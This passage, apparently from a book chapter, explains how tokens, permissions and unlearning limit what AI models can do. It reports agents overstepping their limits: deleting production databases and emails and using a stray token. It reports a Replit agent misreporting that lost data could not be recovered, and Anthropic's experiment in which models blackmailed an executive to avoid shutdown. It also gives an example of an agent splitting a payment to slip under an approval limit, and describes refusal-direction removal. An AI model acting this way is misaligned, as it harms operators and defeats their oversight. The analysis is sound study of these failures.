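Least privilege, a rule that Narayanan and Kapoor borrow from computer security, limits a program to the access it needs. Suppose the firm's assistant has one job, to report freight costs every month. It needs to read the freight folder on the shared drive, but it doesn't need to read the payroll folder or delete anything. The administrator therefore issues a token that only allows it to read files in the freight folder.

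One month an employee asks the assistant to clear the old figures out of a report. The model misunderstands and outputs a request to delete last year's spreadsheets. The request goes through four steps:

1. The assistant's software attaches the token to the request and sends both to the storage service.
2. The service checks that the token is genuine, that it has not expired and that nobody has revoked it.
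3. The service compares the request with the list of what the token covers.
4. The list includes reading but not deleting, so the service returns an error and the spreadsheets stay where they are.

In symbols, for a request to perform operation o on object r at time t:

$$\text{granted} \iff \text{token valid at } t \ \text{ and } \ (o, r) \in \text{scope}$$

The check does not depend on the model's skill or reasons. Even if a better model wrote a more persuasive argument for deleting the files, the result of the check would be the same.

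To revoke the token, the administrator marks it as invalid in the service's records. Every later request that uses it fails at step 2, including requests to read. Revocation doesn't undo earlier access. If the assistant copied the figures into a report last week, they are still there. Any other token the assistant can find also still works. Many services issue tokens that expire after a short time, so a forgotten one stops working even if nobody revokes it.

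### A deleted database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the one its customers were using. The deletion took one request and nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6 in the staging environment, which developers use to try out changes before customers see them. When it found credentials that did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. He writes that he had no idea it could also delete volumes. The deletion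 also erased the backups that PocketOS relied on, which were stored in the same volume.

Crane says that Cursor's built-in instructions and his own project's rules both told the agent to avoid this kind of action. The rule he quotes prohibits destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a volume is not a git command, so the agent went against the purpose of that rule but not its wording. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of what happened inside the model, because the model produced it afterward and it may not match the process that led to the deletion.

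The request itself is better evidence. Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces the same command as Crane's and confirms that the server accepted it because it came with a valid token. The agent's instructions could not block the command, and the token allowed it. Crane also concludes that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

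The two accounts differ over whether Railway's customers could have prevented this. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to a workspace, a project, or an environment within a project, but he admits that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the limits Abdelwahab lists concern where a token works, while Crane also wanted limits on what it could do. A token for managing a live service's domains has to work in production, so restricting it to production would not have protected the production database. Allowing the token to manage domains but not storage would have protected it.

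PocketOS first had to use a three-month-old backup and rebuild recent bookings from payment records and emails. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that PocketOS and Railway both said the data had since been restored. Railway has since changed its system so that volumes deleted through a direct request remain recoverable for 48 hours, as those deleted through its website already did.

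The case supports the weak form of the claim, because a narrower token would have saved the database without any change to the model. It also weakens the assumption that people know what access they have granted, since Crane could not have revoked a power he did not know the token had.

Enforcement can also fail. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a user told Cursor not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed a failure of this kind to a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting that is supposed to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves its plan. In 2026, developers including Anthropic reported that agents had reached systems they were not authorised to use.

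### How much of a score depends on tools

Deleting a database is all or nothing, since a request either succeeds or fails. For other tasks, a model may do part of the work without tools and more of it with them. Developers often test the same model both ways, and subtracting one score from the other gives a rough measure of how much of its performance depends on run-time access:

$$\text{access-dependent part} = \text{score with tools} - \text{score without tools}$$

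Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects, designed to be hard even for specialists. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* reports that, as of February 2026, the model answered 44.4% of the questions correctly without tools and 51.4% when it could search the web and run code. Taking the tools away would therefore have lowered its score by 7 percentage points, or about a seventh, and it would still have answered about 1,110 questions correctly.

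The developer's page also lists rival models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 40.0% without tools and 53.1% with them, which put it behind Gemini 3.1 Pro when neither model had tools and ahead when both did. A user who plans to disconnect the tools therefore can't rely on a ranking of models tested with them.

How much difference tools make depends heavily on the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model, with the same weights but different safeguards. In their system card, Anthropic reports scores with and without tools on two tests. ArXivMath consists of research-level mathematics problems, each with a definite final answer. Chartography requires reading specialised charts, such as wind diagrams and contour maps. The tools for Chartography were an image cropper and a computing environment in which the model could analyse the picture with code.

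| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 points |
| ArXivMath | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 91.33% | 93.88% | 2.55 points |
| Chartography | Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% | 43.6 points |

On ArXivMath, Mythos 5.1 made four attempts at each of 49 problems, so its scores amount to 179 correct attempts out of 196 without tools and 184 with them, a difference of five. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8% without tools and 91.3% with them on the same problems, a difference of one attempt. Anthropic warns that Mythos 5.1 may have seen some of the source papers in training. That would make its score weaker evidence of mathematical skill, but not of what it can do without tools.

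Chartography is much better evidence for the enabled-abilities claim, because removing the tools cut the score roughly in half. But an image cropper cannot read a wind diagram by itself. The extra 43.6 points came from combining the tools with the model's skill in deciding where to crop and what to calculate, and the score should recover as soon as somebody reconnects the tools.

The score without tools is a minimum estimate of what the model can do from its weights and the question alone, because a better prompt might bring out more. Subtracting it from the score with tools gives only the net effect of access. If search results misled Gemini 3.1 Pro on 50 questions it would otherwise have answered correctly, the tools must have helped it with 225 others to produce a gain of 175. The gap also depends on the test. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam are supposed to be hard to answer with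 a quick web search, so the gap would probably be larger on questions about this morning's news.

### The email blackmail experiment

Railway's newer connection for AI agents offers them a fixed list of tools. An agent can still do harm with a tool that its owner meant it to use, as one did with email in an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed list makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

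The researchers gave each model the role of "Alex", an agent that monitored email at a fictional company. Alex could read all of the company's messages and send its own without anyone's approval. Some emails, mixed in with routine ones, showed that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to shut Alex down that afternoon and replace it with another system. Others showed that Johnson was having an affair. In a first demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 controlled a real computer running a simulated email system. It found both pieces of information and sent Johnson a message that hinted at them and set a seven-minute deadline. For the larger experiment, the researchers supplied the emails as text so that they could run the scenario 100 times on each of 16 models from several developers.

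They varied the threat of replacement and a conflict of goals. They usually created the conflict by instructing the model to serve American interests and then having the company adopt a more global outlook. They also wrote the emails to make other responses look hopeless. In the emails, the rest of the board could not be reached, and colleagues had already tried and failed to change Johnson's mind.

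With both the threat and the conflict, the blackmail rate ranged from about 0% for Llama 4 Maverick to 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With neither, no model blackmailed anyone. Six of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Neither | Threat only | Threat and goal conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0% | 86% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 78% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 66% | 79% |
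| GPT-4.1 | 0% | about 0% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0% | 1% | 65% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | about 0% | about 0% |

One reading of these results is that people enabled the behaviour. They gave the model access to the mailbox, let it send emails, placed a secret in the mailbox, and removed the alternatives. The researchers also repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely in two Claude models. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) makes a similar objection to a test by the AI evaluator Apollo Research. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had told a London audience that a chatbot in this test copied itself to another server because it did not want to be shut down. The article replies that, according to the transcripts, the chatbot cared about being shut down only because a human had told it to.

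This objection fits only some of the models in Anthropic's experiment. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to about zero when the researchers stopped giving it a goal, so the assigned goal seems to have been essential. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed Johnson in 86% of runs with no assigned goal, even though the emails said its replacement would have the same priorities.

The other reading is that training disposed the models to blackmail and access gave them the opportunity. Within each condition, all 16 models received the same emails and had the same ability to send messages. In the notation used earlier, the starting text x was the same and only the weights θ differed, yet blackmail rates ranged from about 0% to 96%. Access therefore cannot explain the differences between models. It also wasn't enough to cause blackmail, since the models had the same access in the control runs and blackmailed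 nobody.

The table is not a reliable ranking of how dangerous the models are, because the researchers tuned the scenario on Claude models, and another scenario might have produced higher rates in other models. A small addition to the prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate to 12%. The readings are compatible, because people made both the weights and the mailbox, but they have different implications for what withdrawing the mailbox would achieve. Without a way to send email, no model could have sent Johnson a threat. But the weights that produced the threat would be unchanged, and the same model might behave similarly in another firm's system. In a separate scenario with a goal conflict but no threat of replacement, Claude Opus 4 leaked confidential blueprints to a supposed competitor in 57% of runs.

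Anthropic also tested written prohibitions. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. In a version of the blueprint scenario that included the threat, an instruction not to disclose confidential information reduced leaks from 96% to 75%. The instructions helped, but they were much less reliable than a check that blocks the message.

It is uncertain how far the results apply outside the laboratory. Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use and acknowledges that putting the secret so close to the threat may have prompted the models to use it. The models may also have recognised the scenario as a test. In a further 500 runs, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated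 it was being evaluated. This makes it less likely that the model was only playing along with an obvious fiction, though its statements may not reflect how it produced its output.

These rates come from models that their developers have since replaced several times, so they should not be taken as rates for current models. Anthropic's later reports use a broader automated audit of behaviour. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was its best-behaved model to date on that audit in July 2026, and that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse in September. The audit score covers many kinds of misconduct, so it cannot be converted into a blackmail rate.

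### Working out what the permissions withhold

In Anthropic's demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 inferred that Johnson was having an affair from emails that did not state it. A woman named Jessica wrote that she had found his tie under her bed and asked whether to bring it to dinner. He angrily told her to keep personal things off his work account. A filter that blocked every message containing the word "affair" would have let both emails through.

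The same thing can happen with figures. Suppose the administrator closes the freight folder but leaves the finance folder open. A summary there says that the firm spent 84,000 on logistics in March, including 51,000 on warehousing and 6,000 on packaging. If freight is the only other item, the model can calculate the withheld figure:

$$84{,}000 - 51{,}000 - 6{,}000 = 27{,}000$$

To infer the fact the administrator wanted to protect, the model needs only arithmetic and some idea of what logistics includes, and both are in its weights. The token worked as intended, because the service refused every request for the freight folder, but it only restricted access to a file and didn't prevent that inference.

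Inference has limits too. If the logistics total also includes insurance, which the summary doesn't mention, the answer will be wrong, and the model may not be able to tell. If no permitted file is relevant to freight, the model can only guess. Withholding data can therefore still work, but the administrator has to consider everything that could reveal the fact, including the file that states it. Closing more folders makes inference harder but also makes the assistant less useful. Anthropic recommends comparing what a model can read with what the people it deals with need to know. This would at least stop an assistant that can read all the firm's mail from passing on its inferences to anyone who asks.

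### Permitted steps and an outcome nobody authorised

Permissions usually apply to one operation at a time, but harm can come from a whole sequence. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) argues that this gap explains several recent failures. Users describe a task in ordinary language, software approves or refuses individual operations, and the consequences appear only in the final outcome. A record might show 47 approvals without showing their combined effect.

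Huang also describes two simpler cases. An investor building a product with Replit's coding agent had written his most important restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives, then created 4,000 fake users and told him, wrongly, that the lost data could not be recovered. A researcher at Meta asked an agent to suggest which of her emails to delete and to wait for her approval. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent kept deleting messages until she shut the program down by hand. In both cases, a token that did not permit deletion would have prevented the main damage, even after the agent had lost or ignored its instructions.

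An invented example fits Huang's argument better. A firm lets its assistant pay suppliers up to 500 at a time without approval, and a manager must approve anything larger. A supplier sends an invoice for 4,320. The assistant's instructions are to pay invoices promptly, and the manager is on holiday, so the model outputs nine requests for 480 each. With aᵢ for the amount of payment i, the payment service checks that:

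$$a_i \le 500 \quad \text{for each } i$$

Every payment passes, although together they come to more than eight times the limit:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{9} a_i = 9 \times 480 = 4{,}320$$

No token leaked, no check failed, and narrowing the permission to this one supplier would not have helped. The firm could add a weekly limit on total payments to each supplier, which would catch this sequence. But the assistant might then spread the payments over several weeks, and the firm would need another rule.

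Huang describes proposals for controlling outcomes more directly. One, from Google DeepMind, is to give an agent a task only if software can verify the result automatically. Another is to track how much authority an agent has built up over time. Some coding tools already ask the user to approve a description of the finished product before the agent writes any code. All of these give the checking software more information than a single request would. Automatic verification works best for tasks with a clear finishing point, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. It is much harder to apply to an instruction like "keep our suppliers happy", because nobody has specified what the result should be.

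## Why learned skills outlast access to the training data

Like changing an agent's permissions, deleting a model's training data leaves its weights unchanged. This follows from how training uses each example.

### How one example changes many weights

During training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that comes next in the text and calculates a loss, a number that is larger when the model gave that token a lower probability. In the invented example from earlier, the model gave "back" a probability of 9% after "Instead of turning left, she turned". If the training text continues with "back", the loss is −ln 0.09, or about 2.4. At a probability of 90%, the loss would be about 0.1.

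The algorithm then works out how the loss would respond to a slight increase in each weight. The full list of these responses is the gradient. Finally, it moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. With L for the loss and η for the step size:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}};\ \text{example})$$

A single sentence can therefore alter a great many weights, each by a tiny amount, and "back" becomes slightly more probable the next time.

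Each weight holds only a running total of the adjustments made to it during training. If three examples move a weight by +0.003, −0.001 and +0.002, it ends up 0.004 higher, and that total does not show what each example contributed. The training algorithm needs an example only to calculate the adjustment, so deleting the example from the training data afterwards does not change the weights.

### A line fitted to three points

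A model with only two weights is small enough to check by hand. Its weights are a slope, a, and an intercept, b, and it predicts y = ax + b. Suppose it starts at y = 2x and the algorithm shows it the point (3, 9). The model predicts 6, which is 3 too low. With half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.01, the update is:

$$a = 2 + 0.01 \times 3 \times 3 = 2.09, \qquad b = 0 + 0.01 \times 3 = 0.03$$

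Both weights have changed, and the prediction at x = 4 has risen from 8 to 8.39, although the example contained no information about x = 4.

Suppose the full data set is (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 9). If the algorithm goes through these points many times in small enough steps, it settles close to the least-squares line, which has the smallest total squared error. That line is y = 3.5x − 2, and it predicts 12 at x = 4. If the owner of the third point withdraws it and an engineer deletes the data file, the line still predicts 12. To change the prediction, the engineer has to refit the line without the third point, which gives y = 2x and a prediction of 8.

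Refitting the line requires the other two points, so an engineer who has deleted the whole file cannot do it. She also cannot work out from the line alone what to subtract, because the points (1, 1.5), (2, 5) and (3, 8.5) also produce y = 3.5x − 2, and dropping the third of those points would leave the line unchanged.

A formula gives the line's single best fit exactly, whereas a large network has billions of weights, and its training starts from random values and stops short of any exact optimum. Retraining a network without the withdrawn data can take months, so it serves more as a standard for judging unlearning than as a routine remedy.

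The point (3, 9) was also a third of the line's data, whereas one document is a tiny share of a language model's. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, explain that the exact way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the results. Because this is impractical for large models, they estimate the influence from the slope and curvature of the loss around the finished weights. The same kind of estimate works badly for the line, because it is reliable only when each example has a small effect. It predicts that dropping (3, 9) would lower the value at x = 4 from 12 to about 11.3, but the true value is 8.

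The last difference is that a large network has enough weights to store some of its training examples exactly. The line has only two weights, so it cannot reproduce three points that do not lie on a straight line, and at x = 3 it gives 8.5 instead of 9.

### Books that stay in the weights

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, by A. Feder Cooper and colleagues, measured how much of 200 books could be recovered from 14 models. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training.

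The researchers divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens. For each passage they calculated the probability that a model, given the first 50 tokens, would produce exactly the next 50:

$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} P(\text{token } t \mid \text{all earlier tokens in the passage})$$

This number is normally close to zero. Even a model that gave each correct token a 90% probability would reproduce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. The researchers counted a passage as extractable if p was at least 0.1%. A book's "extraction coverage" is the share of its characters that fall in the second half of at least one extractable passage.

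For Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96.3%. The results for three models under stricter thresholds show how much coverage depends on the model and the book:

| Model | *Harry Potter*, p at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, p at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% |
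| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% |

All three models had trained on Books3, but most of the 200 books had coverage below 2% even in Llama 3.1 70B, so a model does not necessarily memorise a book in its training data. The researchers deliberately picked half of the books, including some popular ones, so the results are not an estimate for Books3 as a whole.

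Lucky guessing cannot explain the high figures. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on books published after Llama 3.1's training, nothing reached the threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations. They also got Llama 3.1 70B to produce a nearly exact copy of the whole Harry Potter book. The text must have been in the weights because, as Cooper and a co-author wrote in earlier work, it could not be anywhere else.

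Many other people also have that text, because users downloaded Llama 3.1 70B from Hugging Face more than 100,000 times in May 2025 alone.

### Skills that no single document holds

A skill such as calculating the slope of a line is harder to remove than a memorised novel because it cannot be traced to one text. Thousands of textbooks, lecture notes and programs contain worked examples with different numbers. Plausibly, training on them moves the weights in partly similar directions, so that the shared method builds up while the particular numbers mostly do not.

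The study by Ruis and colleagues supports this account. They estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had influenced the answers of two models from the company Cohere, one with 7 billion weights and one with 35 billion. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the tallest mountain is, and 40 that required simple mathematical reasoning.

For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. Answers to reasoning questions almost never appeared there, even when they were somewhere in the 5 million documents. Individual documents usually had much less influence on reasoning, and a document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others. Many of the influential documents showed how to reach a solution, using formulas or computer code.

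These estimates come from a sample of the training data and cover only a few kinds of simple mathematics. The researchers did test their method on a smaller scale, by removing the documents it ranked as most influential from a fine-tuning data set and training again. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random.

If a publisher had withheld one algebra textbook before training, the models would probably have learned to calculate slopes anyway. Even withholding every mathematics textbook might not have prevented this, because code was also heavily over-represented among the influential documents.

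Some of what helps a model learn may not come from human writing. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained language models on abstract, structured data before giving them ordinary text, code or mathematics. The early training improved what the models learned later. No author or publisher could withdraw that contribution, because the data did not come from anything they had written.

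### Orders to delete the model

Regulators have had to decide whether a company that obtained data improperly may delete the data but keep the model trained on it. The law firm Skadden (2021) discussed this question in the case of Everalbum, whose app, Ever, stored people's photos and videos.

In 2017 Everalbum added a feature that used face recognition to sort photos by the people in them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, alleged that the company had switched the feature on automatically for most users of its mobile app. It also alleged that Everalbum had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them.

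Under the settlement, which the FTC finalised in May 2021, Everalbum had to delete those people's photos and videos, along with any face-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) quotes the order as covering models developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information. Everalbum therefore could not keep a model by arguing that users' photos had contributed little to it.

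Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called this an "important course correction". According to Harvard's JOLT Digest, he contrasted it with earlier settlements in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook paid $5 billion, but both kept the algorithms they derived from the data.

The FTC made Everalbum delete its face recognition model as well as the photos used to train it. This ends the capability if the company deletes every copy of the model, but it works by destroying the weights, not by withdrawing access to the photos. The method suits a model that only recognises faces, but deleting a general language model to remove one skill would remove all its others too.

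### Two courts on what a model contains

Courts in London and Munich considered in November 2025 whether a trained model contains the works it learned from. They gave different answers.

The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI. Getty Images, a stock-photo agency, had dropped its claim about the training itself, which raised problems of jurisdiction, but still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported into the UK. Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), she accepted that exposure to copyright works alters the weights during training, but found that the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works". The European Audiovisual Observatory also quotes this passage.

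The German music rights organisation GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over nine song lyrics. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the Regional Court found that two versions of OpenAI's model, 4 and 4o, contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and that this memorisation was itself copying under copyright law. An account of the judgment on Mondaq quotes a finding that the memorised tokens' probabilities were "often close to 100%". Cooper and colleagues also used token probabilities to study the memorisation of books.

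The rulings conflict less than they seem to. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty never claimed that Stable Diffusion stored its pictures. Getty argued instead that making the weights would have infringed copyright if Stability AI had made them in the UK. The London judge, unlike the Munich court, therefore did not have to weigh disputed evidence of memorisation. Since memorisation varies so much between models and between works, both findings could also be accurate for the models involved.

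The Munich court went further in 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator company Suno. Suno argued that its model held only "mathematically learned patterns and generalized features", but the court found that two versions of the model contained six songs, according to The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights*. The judges compared the model to a JPEG or an MP3, The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports. Both formats discard some detail but preserve a recognisable copy, and that copy remains if someone deletes the original.

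Neither November ruling is final. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). Getty received permission to appeal on 16 December, according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, and the Court of Appeal in London was due to hear the case in 2026.

For the enabled-abilities claim, it makes little difference which court was right, because copies and learned patterns alike would outlast the training files.

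The Munich order prohibits OpenAI from reproducing the nine lyrics "both in the model and in outputs", in the words of the European Audiovisual Observatory. The court acknowledged that training data is hard to remove from a finished model but still made OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* suggests that developers may need output filters, together with licences or retraining for future versions. Filters would address only the outputs, leaving the lyrics in the model.

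## Refusal training and unlearning

A filter that stops a chatbot from printing song lyrics can also stop it from printing instructions for a weapon. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning methods, describes one that acts while the model is generating its answer. A small classifier checks whether the question concerns forbidden material. If it does, the software looks up the most similar forbidden answer, picks out its key phrases and lowers the scores of the tokens that would spell them out. This changes the scores z after the model has calculated them and leaves the weights θ unchanged.

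Refusal training changes the weights. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a paper on selective refusal, describes a simple version in which researchers fine-tune a model on harmful prompts paired with refusals, using about 700 pairs for each category of harm. They calculate the loss only on the refusal tokens, so training makes a sentence such as "I can't help with that" more probable after a harmful prompt but doesn't contradict what the model learned about chemistry. The training data included no examples of ordinary help. The resulting models passed tests that used only harmful prompts, but the paper calls them unusable in practice because they also refused harmless ones.

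Research on models' internal workings suggests that refusal training needs to change very little. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identified one pattern in these numbers that controlled refusal in 13 open-weight models. When the researchers removed the pattern, the models almost stopped refusing harmful prompts. The pattern existed before refusal training, which seems to have put it to a new use. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that later studies found several patterns, or a more widely spread one, so the single-pattern account is contested. But if removing such patterns is enough to stop refusals, refusal training has left the underlying knowledge in place. This kind of training counts as suppression because people can recover the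 capability with little effort.

### Retraining without the data

Unlearning has a more ambitious aim, which is to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or skills. The strictest standard is exact unlearning, which Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, define by comparison with retraining. Let D_f be the data to forget, D_r the rest of the training data, and U the unlearning procedure:

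$$U(\theta, D_f) \ \overset{d}{=} \ \text{Train}(D_r)$$

The d above the equals sign means "has the same distribution as". Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce different weights. The definition therefore compares the probabilities of all possible results rather than two particular models.

The obvious way to meet this standard is to retrain the model without the unwanted data. Refitting the line without the point (3, 9) was exact unlearning for a model with two weights. For large language models, *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls retraining the gold standard but "computationally prohibitive", and each new request could require retraining again. SISA reduces the retraining by dividing the training data into parts and saving copies of the model during training, so a developer has to repeat only the training that the withdrawn document affected. *LLM Unlearning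 for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes even this as requiring too much computation for large language models.

Exact unlearning is also limited as a way to remove a capability, because it removes the influence of particular data, and a skill such as algebra comes from many documents. To remove the skill, the developer would have to find all of them, and Xu and colleagues observe that a capability may come from records nobody has identified.

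Approximate unlearning edits the existing weights, so the result can differ somewhat from the retrained model. It can take a few hundred updates instead of months of training. The result is less certain, because developers usually check it on a limited set of prompts, and two models can respond the same way to all of those while differing elsewhere. The edit also doesn't change copies that other people have already downloaded.

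### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient ascent moves them the other way for material the developer wants the model to forget, so that the model gives the correct next token a lower probability. On its own this quickly damages everything else, so developers usually add a second term. They minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -L(\theta; D_f) + \lambda \, L(\theta; D_r)$$

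L is the average next-token loss from ordinary training. The minus sign means the total falls as the loss on the forget set, D_f, rises. The second term keeps the loss low on the retain set, D_r, which in practice is a sample of the material worth keeping. The number λ sets the weight of this second term. Each step works as in ordinary training, but uses text from both sets.

One problem is that the loss on the forget set has no maximum. In the earlier example, the model gave "back" a probability of 9%, for a loss of 2.4. At 0.1% the loss is 6.9, and at one in a million it is 13.8. The algorithm can keep raising the loss long after the model has stopped producing the word, and each further step may harm other abilities. It also overshoots the goal, since a model that had never seen the sentence would still give "back" some ordinary probability. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a later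 variant, reduces each example's influence on training as the example's probability falls below the original model's. Ren and colleagues report that this slows the collapse.

Gradient ascent is also indiscriminate. Ren and colleagues give the example of a sentence that says when the author of an imaginary book, *Watermelon on the Moon*, was born. The method penalises "The author of" and "was born in" along with the title, although the model needs those phrases to write about other authors.

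The same survey gives reason to doubt that gradient ascent removes knowledge at all. One experiment it describes compared a model's activations on questions about invented authors that the model had unlearned, was supposed to retain, or had never seen. If unlearning had made the first group unfamiliar, its activations should have resembled those for the never-seen questions. Instead, they formed a separate cluster far from both other groups. Putting an unlearned question next to an ordinary one also spoiled the model's answer to the ordinary one. The model apparently still recognised the unlearned material, which triggered the failure, and this is much closer to trained refusal than to ignorance.

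### Misdirecting the activations

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a method that works on activations instead of output probabilities. They named it Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. It has two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \operatorname*{avg}_{t \in D_f} \lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \operatorname*{avg}_{t \in D_r} \lVert M_\theta(t) - M_0(t) \rVert^2$$

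$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

Here M_θ(t) is the list of activations that the model being edited produces for token t at one chosen layer, and M₀(t) is the list that the original model produces there. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between two lists. The random direction u is a list of numbers scaled to length 1, c sets how far to push the activations along u, and α sets how much weight to give to keeping activations on ordinary text close to the original's. "Avg" means the average over the tokens in the texts.

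The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw u at random and keep it fixed throughout.
2. Run some hazardous text through the model and measure how far its activations are from c·u.
3. Run some ordinary text through both the edited model and the original, and measure how far apart their activations are.
4. Adjust the weights in the chosen layer and the two before it to reduce the combined loss, then repeat with new text.

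Suppose each token had only two activations, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, so the target is (6, 8). A token of hazardous text with activations (1, 2) contributes 5² + 6² = 61 to the forget loss. A token of ordinary text whose activations have drifted from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1) contributes only 0.01 to the retain loss. Multiplying by an α of 1,200, the value Li and colleagues used for their smallest model, raises that to 12. With such a large α, even slight changes to the activations on ordinary text add substantially to the total loss.

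An earlier version of RMU pushed activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice. Li and colleagues then found that a random direction worked equally well and that the unlearning came from making the activations larger, apparently because later layers could not process them. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random direction with one associated with truthfulness. The models still unlearned the hazardous material, and they also did better on a test of truthfulness. RMU evidently disrupts the model's processing of a subject rather than finding and deleting particular facts.

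### The WMDP result

To test RMU, Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Specialists wrote questions about knowledge close to the most dangerous material, such as a step that comes before it, so that publishing the test would not help an attacker.

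The researchers used biology papers that the questions were based on and hacking-related documents from the code-sharing site GitHub as forget sets, and text from Wikipedia as the retain set. They did not train on the questions themselves. They applied RMU to three open-weight models, all now long out of date, and checked general knowledge with MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning; guessing would score 25%.

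| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 |

RMU did much better than other unlearning methods of the time. LLMU, which builds on gradient ascent, lowered Zephyr's biology score only to 59.5% while cutting its MMLU score to 44.7%. RMU was also selective among hazardous fields. The team did not try to unlearn chemistry, and Zephyr's chemistry score stayed at 45.8%.

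Part of any multiple-choice score comes from luck. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly among the four options on the rest, its score s is:

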